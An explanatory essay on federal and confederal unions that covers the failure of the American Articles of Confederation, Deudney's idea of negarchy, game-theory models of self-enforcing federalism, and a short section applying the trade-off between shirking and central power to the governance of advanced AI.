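# Federal and Confederal Constitutions Between Anarchy and Central Rule

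## What lies between anarchy and central rule?

A federal or confederal constitution is an agreement under which several governments accept common rules and institutions while each still governs its own territory. Thirteen American states drew up one such agreement in 1777 and another in 1787. The Swiss cantons, small self-governing states in and around the Alps, date their union to 1291. Twenty-seven European states now form the European Union (EU), which rests on treaties but has laws, courts and a common budget. Non-Western peoples have formed such unions too. Five Haudenosaunee (Iroquois) nations, later six, joined in a confederacy some time between the twelfth and the fifteenth century. Their delegates met in a Grand Council to discuss war, peace and treaties. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Federalism* (2003), the Council could not interfere in any nation's internal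 affairs.

States form such unions to get what they cannot easily get alone, mainly defence and open trade. Aranson (1990), in *Federalism*, quotes the eighteenth-century French philosopher Montesquieu, who argued that a small republic falls to foreign force and a large one to internal faults. Montesquieu hoped a confederation of small republics could escape both fates.

Political scientists use the word anarchy for a system of actors with no common authority able to enforce rules on them. Such a system can be orderly, and two neighbouring states may trade peacefully for a century while living in anarchy, because no authority above them can make either keep its word. Central rule is the opposite extreme, in which one authority makes the final decisions and controls the decisive force. A union between these extremes has members, which are states, cantons or other units that keep their own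 governments, and a centre, which is the union's common institutions.

### Five tests

There are four forms of organisation, from loosest to tightest. In an alliance, states promise to help one another, usually in war, but set up no government over themselves. A confederation has a central body that acts mainly on the member governments and depends on them for money and force. In a federation, the centre and the members each govern individuals directly, and neither may change the division of powers alone. In a unitary state, a single government has final authority and can take back any powers that towns and provinces hold. These forms differ in whom the law applies to, who raises the money, who controls the force, how the union makes decisions, and whether a member may leave.

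An alliance treaty binds only governments. In a confederation, the centre makes decisions and the member governments carry them out, so ordinary citizens rarely deal with the centre. A citizen of a federation is subject to the laws of two governments. Control over money and troops also becomes more centralised from alliance to unitary state. Allies pay for and command their own troops. The centre of a confederation sends its members requisitions, demands for money or soldiers that each member must raise itself. A federal centre levies its own taxes and keeps its own army, though the members may keep armed forces too. In a unitary state, one government controls both the treasury and the army.

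Allies decide by agreement, and each judges for itself. Confederations usually count votes by member and often allow vetoes. In a federation, elected legislators make ordinary law by majority, but no level of government can change the division of powers alone. An ally can leave by withdrawing from the treaty or letting it lapse. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists a legal right to leave among the typical features of a confederation, but federations rarely grant one. A province of a unitary state has only the rights the central government chooses to give it.

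A federation differs from a unitary state in how secure local governments' powers are, not in how much those governments do. The economist Aranson distinguishes decentralization that the constitution fixes from decentralization that the centre grants and can revoke. American cities have the second kind, because each state's government decides how much authority its cities have and sometimes where their boundaries run. A unitary state can also give its towns a great deal of authority while keeping the power to take it back.

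The Articles of Confederation, the first American constitution, come close to a pure confederation, and readers can apply all five tests to the full text in the National Archives' *Articles of Confederation (1777)*. Each state kept its sovereignty and had one vote in Congress. A common treasury paid for war, but the states supplied it in proportion to the value of their land, and only their own legislatures could levy the taxes. Congress set quotas of soldiers in proportion to each state's white population, and the states had to raise, clothe and arm the men. These requisitions were legally binding, but Congress had no stated means of collecting from a state that ignored one. War, treaties, borrowing and spending needed the votes of nine states, and an amendment needed the consent of every state legislature. The Articles departed from the pure form by letting Congress appoint courts to try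 individuals accused of piracy and by making the union "perpetual", which a textbook confederation is not.

| Union | Whom the law addresses | Who raises the money | Who holds the force | How it decides | May a member leave? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| American Confederation, 1781–1789 | State governments, with few exceptions | States, on requisition | States: militias and troops raised on requisition | One vote per state; nine of thirteen on major matters, all to amend | No; the union is perpetual |
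| United States after 1789 | Individuals | Centre and states, each by its own taxes | Federal army and state militias | Majorities in two chambers, with a presidential veto | No right stated; the Civil War closed the question |
| Switzerland, 1815–1848 | Cantonal governments | Mainly cantons | Cantons, which supply contingents | One vote per canton; three-quarters for war, peace and alliances | No right stated |
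| Switzerland after 1848 | Individuals | Centre (at first mainly customs duties) and cantons | Cantonal contingents at first, a federal army later | Two chambers; a double majority to amend the constitution | No right stated |
| European Union | Governments and individuals | Mainly member governments | Members | A double majority among governments on most laws; unanimity on tax, foreign policy and treaty change | Yes |

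A double-majority voting rule requires both a majority of people and a majority of members. The EU and Switzerland use such rules with different thresholds and for different purposes.

The EU is not clearly a federation or a confederation. Its law resembles that of a federation, since under the rule of direct effect individuals can rely on much of it in their national courts. In its finances and military power, it resembles a loose confederation. It has no army, and a member may leave, as the United Kingdom did in 2020. No American state could lawfully leave the union, even under the Articles of Confederation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that many scholars would count the EU as a confederation, but it also notes several federal elements and elsewhere calls the EU a hybrid.

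The older cases are also hard to classify. In *Designing Federalism*, Filippov, Ordeshook and Shvetsova (2004) doubt that any definition could sort states into federal and unitary without many qualifications. The United States relied largely on state militias until the middle of the nineteenth century, so on the test of force it long looked half confederal. A country's label is also a poor guide to how much revenue goes to its regional and local governments. In 1997 they took 43 per cent of all government revenue in Switzerland, 42 per cent in the United States and 33 per cent in Germany, but only 6 per cent in Belgium, which is also a federation. In Spain, whose constitution does not mention federalism, they took 19 per cent. The five tests are more useful as five separate choices, which the founders of a union can combine in different ways and their successors can change one at a time.

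### Negarchy

Much writing on international politics offers only two possibilities: states live in anarchy, or some power rules over them. Deudney (1995), in *The Philadelphian system*, rejected that choice. Daniel Deudney, an American political scientist, coined the word negarchy for an order in which actors bind and check one another, so that neither anarchy nor hierarchy prevails. (Hierarchy here means order through subordination.)

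Deudney's *Bounding Power* (2007) calls anarchy and central rule "fundamentally alike" because people under both lack adequate restraints on violence. In this argument, people are secure when something restrains those who could do them violence. Under anarchy, the only restraints on a neighbour may be distance, terrain and the limits of weapons. Anarchy can be tolerable where these restraints are strong. But as weapons gained reach and power, the area within which people could do one another intense harm grew, and Deudney thinks anarchy across such an area is incompatible with security. A single ruler removes the danger from neighbours, but the ruler's own power is unrestrained. John Locke, whom Deudney quotes, thought a person much worse off exposed to the arbitrary power of one man commanding 100,000 than to that of 100,000 single men.

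Power in a negarchy is limited because others can refuse to go along with it. A legislature can deny money, a court can void an order, and a member government can hold back its militia. Deudney's chief example is the American Union from 1787 to 1861. The centre had no monopoly of legitimate violence, so the Union was not fully a state, but its members had too little autonomy for it to be a system of separate states. As a small sign of this, Deudney cites the historian James McPherson's observation that Americans generally used "United States" as a plural noun before the Civil War and as a singular one afterwards.

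The example is strong evidence that a third kind of order can exist, but weaker evidence that such an order lasts, since the system ended in civil war after 74 years. Deudney also grants that its origins owed something to particular conditions of time and place. In a review of *Bounding Power*, Takashi Inoguchi (2008) raised two further objections. The first was that Deudney draws on a single, Western tradition, although republican ideas also appear in the history of many non-Western countries. This does little to weaken the concept, since cases such as the Haudenosaunee confederacy would add to its evidence. Inoguchi also asked how the world could reach a global union without the violence and rigid hierarchy that Deudney wants to avoid. This objection is harder to answer from the American case, because the American states had already fought a war together when they formed their union.

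### Two dangers

If the centre of a union is weak, its members can shirk, that is, fail to contribute or comply while still enjoying what the union provides. Suppose thirteen members each owe an equal share of the cost of a common army. A member that withholds its share saves all of it, and the army shrinks by only a thirteenth. Every member can see this and knows that the others can too, so even a willing member hesitates to pay first.

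A strong centre may encroach on its members by taking powers or resources that the constitution leaves to them. Once it has its own taxes and soldiers, it can act without the members' help, and members that have lost their revenue and militias have little means to resist.

Reducing one danger tends to worsen the other, a trade-off that political scientists have since modelled formally. Alexander Hamilton and James Madison, who defended the proposed American constitution in *The Federalist Papers*, wanted central enforcement and laws that applied directly to individuals, because a centre that had to work through the states could not count on all of them to comply. Their opponents, the Anti-Federalists, feared that a centre with these powers would gradually usurp those of the states. A member can protect itself against that with a veto, its own armed forces or a right to leave, but each of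 these also helps a member that simply does not want to pay.

The eighteenth-century philosophers Jean-Jacques Rousseau and Immanuel Kant disagreed about whether a union of states should be able to coerce its members. Rousseau, commenting on a plan for peace in Europe, held that the union's joint forces must be stronger than any single state and that secession must be illegal. Kant proposed a federation with no coercive power over its members, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains. Such power would let a union compel a reluctant member, but also crush an innocent one.

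The trade-off may be looser than these two plans suggest. Hamilton and Madison argued that overreach should be prevented through the composition of the central authority rather than by limiting its powers in a field such as defence. If the members have seats and votes in the centre, they may be able to strengthen it without giving up control to it. But those seats and votes depend on constitutional rules, and Filippov and colleagues point out that no constitutional clause can guarantee its own enforcement. Politicians have to find it in their interest to uphold the clause. Rules are self-enforcing when every party has reason to keep them, given what the others will do if it breaks them.

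Federations tend to drift toward either break-up through secession or centralization, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. This pattern is some evidence that divided authority causes the drift, but not proof, because many countries adopted federal constitutions when their peoples were already in conflict, and some of them might have broken up under any constitution.

### The question in debates about AI

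Advanced AI could pose the same two dangers. Suppose that AI systems come to do most of the work of firms, laboratories and armies, and that whoever wins one round of competition enters the next with more power. Actors willing to sacrifice honesty, caution or care for the weak may then gain a little in every round, until the most ruthless hold most of the power. Part of this problem is a failure of coordination. Both sides in an arms race would be better off with smaller arsenals if each could trust the other's promise to limit its own. The harder part concerns actors that want growth or conquest for its own sake. No bargain will make them hold back, so others must prevent them from arising or keep them from growing strong.

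Restraining competition might require limits on what kinds of AI anyone may build, on how fast military power may grow, or on both, and someone would have to monitor and enforce them. An authority with that much power could become a tyranny, or could through incompetence stop a society from changing while it still had much to learn. It is also uncertain how bad unrestrained competition would be, since even ruthless competitors need intelligence and may need cooperation, and some of what people value may survive along with these. The case for restraint is still strong enough that many people who worry about AI want some, but the danger of tyranny makes them unwilling to have one ruler impose it. A union that could enforce a short list of limits, with no single authority able to lengthen the list at will, would let them avoid choosing between unrestrained competition and a single ruler.

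## Why did the American Articles of Confederation fail?

The Articles of Confederation came into force in March 1781 and lasted until 1789. Congress owed large debts from the War of Independence and could not pay even the interest in full. It twice asked the states to let it levy a tax, and each time one state's refusal was enough to block the plan. The second plan failed in February 1787, six days before Congress called the convention that replaced the Articles.

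### The provisions

Article II of the Articles of Confederation left each state every power not "expressly delegated" to Congress. The Articles did not mention a federal tax, so Congress could not claim that its duty to pay for wars implied a power to tax. State legislatures also controlled the delegates to Congress. They chose the delegates every year, paid them and could recall them at any time. No delegate could serve more than three years in any six.

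Each state had one vote, so Georgia had the same voting power as Virginia, even though Congress asked Virginia to pay sixteen times as much in 1786. Major decisions, including those on borrowing and spending, needed the votes of nine of the thirteen states, and nearly all others needed seven, however many states were present. An absence therefore had the same effect as a vote against. Any five states could block a major decision, and a single state could block an amendment to the Articles.

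The Articles created no separate executive and no general system of courts. Congress could set up courts for piracy and for ships captured at sea, and could arrange a court for a dispute between two states. If the two states could not agree on judges, Congress named three people from every state in the union, the parties struck out names in turn until thirteen remained, and seven to nine of those were drawn by lot. The judgment was final, but Congress had no officers to carry it out. No federal court could order a citizen to pay a federal tax or punish a state treasurer for keeping federal money. In Article XIII the states promised to abide by the decisions of Congress, but a 1781 proposal to let Congress use force against a state that broke this promise was not adopted.

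### One requisition, from Congress to a state treasury

Congress made its requisition for 1786 on 2 August. The resolution, which the digital library Documenting the American South reproduces, asked the states for $3,777,062 by the following 1 January. Nearly half was for debts to foreign lenders, and about two-fifths was for a year's interest on debts to Americans. Less than an eighth was for the government itself, including its few soldiers.

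Congress divided such sums roughly by population. The Articles prescribed dividing them by land values, but the economic historian Farley Grubb doubts that Congress ever applied that rule. In *The Distribution of Congressional Spending During the American Revolution, 1775-1780* (2008), he suggests that reliable valuations were too hard to obtain in wartime.

Each state had to pay a little over half of its quota in specie (gold and silver coin) and could pay the rest in certificates called indents. A citizen who had lent money to Congress took the bond to a federal loan officer in the state and received an indent for the interest due. The citizen could use the indent to pay state taxes, and the state could then send it to Congress as part of its quota. This let Congress pay interest on its domestic debt without coin. Congress also barred loan officers from issuing indents in a state until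 the legislature had voted enough money to meet the requisition, which gave bondholders a reason to press their legislature to comply.

The Board of Treasury, which ran Congress's finances, sent the resolution to the governors, who laid it before their legislatures. Each legislature then had to pass a tax, its collectors had to gather the money, and its treasurer had to send it on. In a circular of 1786, the Board explained that little money arrived because legislatures mixed federal taxes with their own and relied on direct taxes, whose yield depended on how diligent and honest the collectors were. They also let taxpayers pay too much in indents and too little in coin.

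Some states changed the terms of payment or refused to pay at all. Rhode Island and New Jersey made their own paper money acceptable for federal taxes. Congress rejected this in September 1786 (*Resolution by the Continental Congress concerning the payment of state requisitions*, Documenting the American South). Rhode Island's notes did not circulate outside the state, and if Congress took paper from two states, it would have to take it from all. New Jersey went further and refused to pay an entire requisition, arguing that its people had already paid enough through duties on goods imported through New York and Philadelphia.

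### How much the states paid

The states met roughly half of their quotas in 1781 and 1782, according to the magazine Financial History (2017). The main evidence for later years is the account in the Board's circular, also in Documenting the American South. By its figures, the states had paid $3.45 million of the $8.2 million requested between September 1782 and 30 June 1786, or 42 per cent. The Board's totals of $11,977,062 requested and $8,523,252 unpaid give a lower figure, 29 per cent, because they include the requisition of August 1786 but no payments after 30 June.

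| What is counted | Share paid |
|---|---|
| Quotas for 1781 and 1782 | About 50% |
| All requisitions in the Board's account | 29% |
| The same, without the August 1786 requisition | 42% |
| The same, counting only payments credited as coin | 33% |
| The August 1786 requisition alone | 2% or less |

Even the coin figure includes $256,445 of supplies from South Carolina, which the Treasury had agreed to count as coin.

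Estimates of how much the states paid toward the August 1786 requisition range from nothing to 2 per cent. Financial History (2015) gives the highest figure, about $75,000. *The Rise of the Righteous Anger* (2005), by the legal scholar Calvin Johnson, gives $663, less than a fiftieth of one per cent. Johnson's later article, *Impost Begat Convention*, reports that no state paid anything. The estimates may differ because they use different dates or treat certificates differently.

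Certificates also make it hard to say what counts as payment. From 1782 Pennsylvania used state certificates to pay its citizens the interest Congress owed them. It accepted the certificates back as taxes and claimed credit for them against its requisitions. When Congress tried to ban the practice, Pennsylvania exchanged its citizens' federal bonds for state bonds and counted the interest or principal owed on the federal bonds toward its quota. By 1786, according to Financial History, Pennsylvania, New York and Maryland held nearly a third of the national debt. These states were meeting part of the union's obligations, mainly to their own citizens, but in a form that gave Congress no money to spend.

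Congress needed coin to pay its foreign creditors and cover its running costs. A Treasury account in Documenting the American South, closed on 30 June 1786, shows that the states had sent $251,102 in coin. Pennsylvania and Maryland sent 72 per cent of it, Rhode Island sent $201, and New Hampshire, the Carolinas and Georgia sent none. The Board of Treasury calculated that over two and a half years the coin it received had exceeded the cost of civil government by only $39,032. It told the governors that the Confederacy "must inevitably be dissolved" unless the states found a better way to supply the treasury. In 1787 the Board paid the interest on its Dutch loans by borrowing again, on worse terms.

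Poverty was only part of the reason the states paid so little. Coin was scarce, and the years from 1785 to 1788 were a depression. But the political scientist Keith Dougherty (2000), in *The History of State Compliance*, found that the states were better able to raise money at the end of the war, yet less willing to comply with requisitions. That fits the fall in payments from about half of the wartime quotas to almost nothing in 1786.

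### Two import duties

A federal duty on imports would have given Congress coin without requisitions, and it was easier to collect than a land tax. On 3 February 1781 Congress asked the states for power to levy 5 per cent on most imported goods until it had paid off the war debt. The Articles came into force less than a month later. The Center for the Study of the American Constitution's *Grant of Power to Collect Import Duties, 3 February 1781* (2024) explains that this turned the request into an amendment that needed the approval of all thirteen states. By the autumn of 1782 only Rhode Island still refused, arguing that a federal tax would violate its sovereignty. Virginia withdrew its consent that December for a similar reason, which ended the plan.

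Congress tried again in April 1783 and made concessions. The new duty would last no more than 25 years. The states would appoint the collectors, though only Congress could dismiss them. Congress also asked the states for another $1.5 million a year, raised through whatever taxes they preferred. The same centre's *Grant of Temporary Power to Collect Import Duties* (2024) shows that no part of the plan could take effect until every state agreed.

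This time New York refused. It had approved the first duty in 1781, while British troops held New York City. By the time it considered the second, it was collecting its own duty on goods entering the port, and Johnson puts that income at between a third and more than half of the state's revenue. Consumers in New Jersey and Connecticut paid part of this duty when they bought goods imported through New York. If the state had given it up, New Yorkers would have had to pay higher land taxes.

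New York's Senate rejected the plan in April 1785. A year later the legislature accepted it on the condition that the state's own tax administration and courts handle collection and that New York could pay Congress in its newly printed paper money. Congress could not pay Dutch lenders with New York paper, and it would have had to accept worse paper from other states. The centre's *New York Chronology, 1777–1790* (2023) records that Congress asked the state twice in August 1786 to reconsider. The Assembly refused for the last time on 15 February 1787.

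Johnson thinks the Confederation would have survived with minor changes if Congress had won this tax. On that view, the amendment rule did as much damage as the lack of any means to enforce requisitions. The states could have repaired the bad system of finance, but New York profited from it and could block the repair alone. Johnson grants that his claim is speculation. The plan of 1783 also gives reason to doubt it, because Congress would still have depended on the states for that further $1.5 million a year.

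### Why the states withheld money

Hamilton gave the best-known diagnosis in *Federalist* No. 15, published in December 1787. He thought the basic error of the Articles was to make laws for states as collective bodies instead of for the individuals in them. A law without a penalty for disobedience is only advice, and penalties can come from courts or from armed force. A court can punish an individual, but Hamilton thought only an army could punish a state, so enforcing a law against a state would mean war.

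Hamilton also thought that governments feel less shame than individuals do, because the members of an assembly share the blame for its decisions. When some states fell behind, the others asked why they should pay more than their partners. The University of Louisville's *On the Defects in the Articles of Confederation* explains that later papers in the series found the same weakness in the Greek and Dutch confederations. Hamilton was describing how requisitions worked in practice. They were legally binding, and Congress still insisted on this in 1786.

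Dougherty (2000), in *Collective Action and the Provision of Public Goods*, explains the same failure through incentives. National defence is a public good, so every state benefits from it whether or not it has paid. Dougherty argues that requisitions may have helped Congress buy supplies efficiently but gave the states no reason to contribute.

Under the quotas of 1786, Virginia's share was about 17 per cent and Georgia's about 1 per cent. Suppose that each dollar Congress spent brought Americans three dollars' worth of benefits, and that each state enjoyed them in proportion to its quota. Virginia would get back 51 cents in benefits for every dollar it paid, and Georgia 3 cents. Each state would therefore do better to keep its dollar and let the others pay, even though the union as a whole would triple its money. Dougherty and Cain (1997), in *Marginal cost sharing and the Articles of Confederation*,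 use a simple public-goods analysis to show why rational states would not share costs as the Articles intended. In Dougherty's own model of a pure public good, typically only one state contributes, or none does.

That prediction is too pessimistic if taken literally. Nine states sent at least some coin in the account that closed in June 1786, and the states together had paid two-fifths of what Congress had asked for since 1782. Dougherty's *An Empirical Test of Federalist and Anti-Federalist Theories of State Contributions, 1775-1783* (2009) uses wartime data on troops to test two explanations of why states contributed. The Federalists held that state politicians contributed when the Continental army protected their own state's interests, while the Anti-Federalists held that they contributed out of duty to the Union. The pattern of contributions fitted the Federalist explanation better, with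 one caveat.

An army camped in Virginia defends Virginians more than it defends anyone else, so Virginia gains more than 17 per cent of the benefit and has more reason to pay. This would also help explain why compliance fell after the peace, when Congress wanted money mostly for old debts. Grubb's work on wartime spending supports this reasoning. Congress asked the states for resources in proportion to population but spent them where the fighting was, which from 1776 to 1780 was mostly in the middle states. Grubb suggests this imbalance may have weakened the southern states' commitment to the union.

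The history of paper money seems at first to count against both Hamilton and Dougherty. Congress paid for most of the early war by printing about $200 million in Continental dollars, which it asked the states to collect through taxes and send in for burning. By 1790 the states had sent in $119.5 million, about 60 per cent, according to Grubb's *The Continental Dollar* (2008). In *State Redemption of the Continental Dollar, 1779-1790* (2012), Grubb found that from 1781 the states as a whole stayed well ahead of the schedule Congress had set, even though Congress had no more power to enforce it than any other requisition.

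But complying cost the states little, and some compliance was rewarded. Congress credited forty dollars in notes as one silver dollar, so the whole $119.5 million was worth only about $3 million in coin. Between $32 million and $41 million of it came in under a 1780 scheme that let a state issue one new dollar of its own for every twenty old ones it sent. The states sent no notes between late 1783 and mid-1786. They resumed when it became clear that the states and the union would settle their accounts, presumably because each wanted credit in the settlement. Compliance also varied widely between states. Delaware, Massachusetts and New Hampshire had filled their quotas by the end of September 1782, while South Carolina and Georgia have no recorded remittances in the 1780s. Hamilton was therefore too sweeping, since states did obey some demands that carried no penalty, though mainly when obeying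 cost them little or benefited them.

Shays' Rebellion tested the system in an emergency. In 1785 Congress had requisitioned $3 million from the states, four times the previous year's levy, and Macmillan's *The Requisition of 1785 and Shays's Rebellion, 1786–1787* notes that 40 per cent of it was for Americans who held government bonds. In Massachusetts, heavy taxes and debts drove farmers to take up arms in 1786 and close the courts. Congress asked the states to pay for troops. Cain and Dougherty (1999), in *Suppressing Shays' Rebellion*, found that the states could have funded a national army but did not. Massachusetts put down the revolt in early 1787 with its own militia, which private lenders largely financed.

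The rebellion also suggests a motive that the public-goods model leaves out. A legislature that collected federal taxes in full risked a revolt at home, so it had reason to spare its taxpayers even if it expected every other state to pay. According to the History Cooperative, supporters of the new Constitution blamed the legislatures for giving in to taxpayers and debtors who wanted relief. This motive and the hope that others would pay both reduced what Congress received, but the totals cannot show how much of the shortfall each caused.

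### The case for withholding

Some writers see the states' reluctance to pay as a merit of the Articles. *The Articles of Confederation Shows the Need for Direct Taxation* defends this view on the grounds that a central government cannot easily grow too powerful if it must get its money from its member states. Opponents of the import duty made much the same argument at the time. Abraham Yates of New York compared Congress's request with the British ministry's attempts to enlarge the powers of the Crown.

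The states might even have managed without a stronger Congress. The Mises Institute's *Conceived in Liberty, Volume 5* quotes the historian E. James Ferguson, who judged that most states would probably have paid off the bulk of the debt by cheap methods, leaving Congress with few functions and little reason to ask for more power. This is plausible for the debts owed to Americans, since Pennsylvania, New York and Maryland had already taken over bonds. But taking over bonds would not have repaid the French and Dutch loans, which required coin, or covered the cost of a common defence.

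Withholding money was also a poor check on Congress, because the states did not do it only when Congress had overreached. In 1786 they withheld money for loans that, as the Board of Treasury reminded them, they had all agreed to, even though the government could barely pay its own officials. The cost fell on foreign lenders and on the states that had paid. If Johnson is right that the blocked duties led to the new Constitution, the states that guarded their sovereignty most jealously helped create a much stronger central government.

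### What the Constitution of 1787 changed

| Feature | Articles of Confederation | Constitution of 1787 |
|---|---|---|
| Powers of the centre | Only those "expressly delegated" | A list of powers, and all laws "necessary and proper" to carry them out |
| Representation | One vote per state; delegates subject to recall | House seats by population; two senators per state, who vote individually; no recall |
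| Ordinary laws | Seven states, or nine on major matters | A majority in each chamber and the president's signature, or two-thirds of each chamber without it |
| Revenue | Requisitions on the states | Federal taxes on individuals and goods; no state import duties without Congress's consent, except to cover inspection costs |
| Paper money | Congress and states could issue it | States may not issue it |
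| Armed force | Troops that states raised to fill quotas | A federal army; Congress may also call out state militias |
| Executive | Committees and officials under Congress | A president |
| Courts | Piracy, captures at sea and disputes between states | Federal courts with power over individuals; federal law binds state judges |
| Amendment | All thirteen legislatures | Three-quarters of the states, after a proposal by two-thirds of each chamber or by a convention |

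The changes to revenue and courts addressed the problem Hamilton had identified. An importer who refused to pay a federal duty now faced a customs officer and a federal judge, and no state legislature had to vote the money. This also removed the problem in Dougherty's model, because a state could no longer withhold its share while the others paid theirs. Congress passed its first import duties in July 1789.

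The states kept a large role in the new system. Their legislatures chose the senators, each state had equal weight in the Senate, and the militias remained. Madison called the result partly national and partly federal. The University of Louisville's *On Federalism and the Nature of the Union* gives two of his examples: the government was national in acting directly on the people and federal in having a Senate that represented the states.

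The framers also changed the rule for adopting a constitution. The Articles had required every state to agree to an amendment, but the new Constitution would take effect among any nine states that ratified it. A state that refused an amendment under the Articles kept the arrangement it preferred, as New York had kept its port duty, but a state that refused the Constitution would be left outside the union. More than 70 per cent of the delegates to New York's ratifying convention had won election as opponents of the Constitution. While they debated, New Hampshire became the ninth state to ratify. Johnson points out that New York City might plausibly have broken away to rejoin the union, leaving the rest of the state landlocked and paying duties at the city's port. On 26 July 1788 the convention ratified the Constitution by 30 votes to 27.

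## When do a union's members and its centre both have reason to keep the rules?

The taxing power that Congress gained in 1787 made it harder for the states to shirk but easier for the centre to encroach on them. In *Self-Enforcing Federalism*, De Figueiredo and Weingast (1997) use game theory, the mathematics of decisions that depend on what others decide, to work out when neither the states nor the centre would gain by breaking the rules. They start with no centre, then add one, and finally let the members decide how strong to make it.

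### Cooperation without a centre

A simple model has n states with no government above them. Each year, every state pays either $1 or nothing towards a common good such as defence. Each dollar produces benefits worth θ (theta) dollars, which all the states share equally whether or not they paid. Since θ is greater than 1, the states gain if they all pay. But, as with requisitions, a state gets back only θ/n of each dollar it pays, which is less than $1, so in any single year it does better to pay nothing.

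Repetition can change that. Suppose each state pays as long as all the others have always paid, and stops for good once any state has shirked. Game theorists call this strategy a grim trigger. A state that shirks saves a dollar now but loses its gains from the union in every later year. How much the loss matters depends on δ (delta), the value today of a dollar next year. Governments that are impatient, or that doubt the union will last, have a low δ. The states will go on paying only if

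δ ≥ (1 − θ/n) / (θ − θ/n)

With θ = 1.25 and δ = 0.75, each state gains 25 cents a year if everyone pays, a stream worth $1.00 today (0.25 divided by 1 − 0.75). In a union of five, a state that shirks collects a fifth of the $5.00 in benefits that the other four produce, which is also $1.00. It gains nothing by shirking, so cooperation just holds. In a union of thirteen, a shirker collects a thirteenth of $15.00, or about $1.15. That is more than the $1.00 it gives up, so cooperation collapses.

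At these values, five is the largest group that can cooperate. Thirteen states could cooperate if each dollar produced $1.30 in benefits, or if δ rose to about 0.79. Without such a change, no other strategy would let them cooperate, because a grim trigger is the harshest punishment that the states would actually carry out. The calculation assumes that every state can see who has paid, and cooperation is harder when they cannot.

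### Adding a centre

De Figueiredo and Weingast now add a central government that collects the money and provides the common good. Each state can pay, shirk or leave. The centre catches a shirker with probability q and fines it f dollars. A state that shirks saves $1 and expects to lose qf dollars, so it pays only if qf is at least 1. The fine must be at least $2 if the centre catches half of all shirkers, and at least $10 if it catches one in ten.

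Under the Articles, Congress knew which states had not paid but could not fine them, so q was high and f was zero. With these values, no state in the model would pay anything, whereas the states actually paid part of what Congress requisitioned.

The centre must also have reason to spend the money on its members. Suppose it spends a share x of each dollar on public goods for them, and each dollar spent is again worth θ. A member receives θx for every dollar it pays and leaves if that is less than $1, so x must be at least 1/θ. The centre keeps 1 − x of each dollar, year after year. It could instead take the whole dollar once, but the members would then leave and it would get nothing more. Taking everything is better for the centre if x is above δ. A lasting union therefore needs an x between 1/θ and δ.

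With θ = 1.25 and δ = 0.75, no such x exists. Members would insist on at least 80 cents of each dollar, but a centre that had to return more than 75 cents would rather take the money and lose the union. The centre can hold the union together only by raising θ to at least 1.33, which means making each dollar go further, for example by running one navy instead of thirteen. If θ rises to 1.5, any x between 0.67 and 0.75 will work.

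Once θ reaches 1/δ (1.33 here), however, any number of states could cooperate without a centre if they can see one another's payments. In this model, a centre is therefore worth having only if it makes the money more productive or if the states cannot tell who has paid.

De Figueiredo and Weingast next add a cost of leaving to their model. The cost might be lost trade, but their main example is the force a centre may use against a member that secedes. Exit costs weaken members in two ways. A member will put up with worse treatment before it leaves, which lowers the minimum the centre must return to keep it. And if departing members have to buy the centre off, as they assume, the centre has less to fear from a mass departure, which lowers the maximum it can credibly promise. If c is the exit cost, x must lie between (1 − c(1 − δ))/θ and 1 − (1 − δ)(1 + δc).

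| θ | Exit cost | Least x for which members stay | Most the centre will return | Most a member can get per $1 paid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.25 | None | 0.80 | 0.75 | No workable share |
| 1.50 | None | 0.67 | 0.75 | $1.13 |
| 1.50 | $0.50 | 0.58 | 0.66 | $0.98 |

With an exit cost of 50 cents, a member gets back at most 98 cents for each dollar it puts in. It would stay, because losing 2 cents a year is cheaper than paying 50 cents to leave. But a state that foresaw this would not have joined.

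### What a written constitution does

When θ is 1.5 and leaving is free, the union can last at any x from 0.67 to 0.75. At 0.67 the members only break even, and at 0.75 each gains about 13 cents on the dollar. The value of x within this range depends on what the members will tolerate. A threat to leave works only if they carry it out together.

Suppose the centre of a thirteen-member union promises to return 75 cents to each member every year, and one year it returns nothing. It gains $9.75. If one member leaves and the other twelve stay in the hope of better treatment, the centre loses 25 cents a year from then on, which is worth 75 cents today, so it is still $9 ahead. If all thirteen leave, the centre's future losses are worth $9.75 today, which cancels the gain.

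Each member therefore needs to know what the others will treat as a breach. In the model, the members vote on this before the union begins. They choose 0.75, the highest share the centre will accept, and all leave if it ever returns less. De Figueiredo (2005), in *Self-Enforcing Federalism*, the published version of the work, describes a constitution as a focal solution, one that people settle on because they expect others to do the same. A clear prohibition can define a breach better than a number can. The American Constitution forbids Congress to tax exports, and every state would notice if Congress did. Weingast (1997), in *The Political Foundations of Democracy and the Rule of the Law*, applies the same reasoning to citizens and rulers. Citizens want different things from the state, so it is hard for them to agree unaided on which abuses to resist.

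A constitution helps in this way only if members would be willing to act together once they knew where the line was.

De Figueiredo and Weingast illustrate the argument with American history. They think the Articles of Confederation failed partly because Congress could have either no power to tax or a power with no clear limit, and the Anti-Federalists preferred none. The record doesn't fully fit this account, since New York blocked the import duty proposed in 1783 even though that plan set limits.

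Their account of the nullification crisis is more persuasive. Around 1830, radicals in South Carolina claimed that a state could set aside federal laws within its borders, and the state set aside a federal tariff. If every state had claimed that power, the centre could no longer have punished shirking. President Andrew Jackson defeated the doctrine but also built wide agreement that the federal government should stay out of most economic matters. His Democratic Party had strong reason to respect that limit, because doing so won it elections in the South. It controlled the presidency and both chambers in eight of the sixteen Congresses between 1829 and 1861. The limit held for about a generation, enforced mainly by voters. It also protected slavery, which was much of its appeal to white Southerners. Rules that the parties to a bargain have reason to keep can still be terrible for people excluded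 from it, as this one was for enslaved people.

China has no effective constitutional limit on its central government. In the 1980s the national government let the provinces collect taxes, pass on an agreed sum and keep the rest. After the Tiananmen Square killings in 1989, Premier Li Peng tried to take this autonomy back. The governor of Guangdong refused at a meeting of provincial governors, and so many others sided with him that Li gave way. Provinces can evidently resist together without a legal text, at least when their governors are in one room and the threat to all of them is obvious. Their success did not last, as a national tax reform in 1994 moved much of the revenue back to Beijing.

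### Who decides how strong the centre is

In the last part of the model, the centre's strength is no longer fixed. The members choose it before the union begins, and they face a trade-off. The right to call up state militias, for example, makes each dollar spent on defence more effective, which raises θ. It also makes secession easier to punish, which raises exit costs and therefore the share that the centre can keep. De Figueiredo and Weingast assume that each further grant of power raises θ by less than the one before and exit costs by more.

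The table below uses invented figures with that pattern. δ is again 0.75, and the centre returns the most that it can credibly promise.

| Power of the centre | θ | Exit cost | Share returned | Member receives per $1 | Centre keeps per $1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 1.40 | None | 0.75 | $1.05 | $0.25 |
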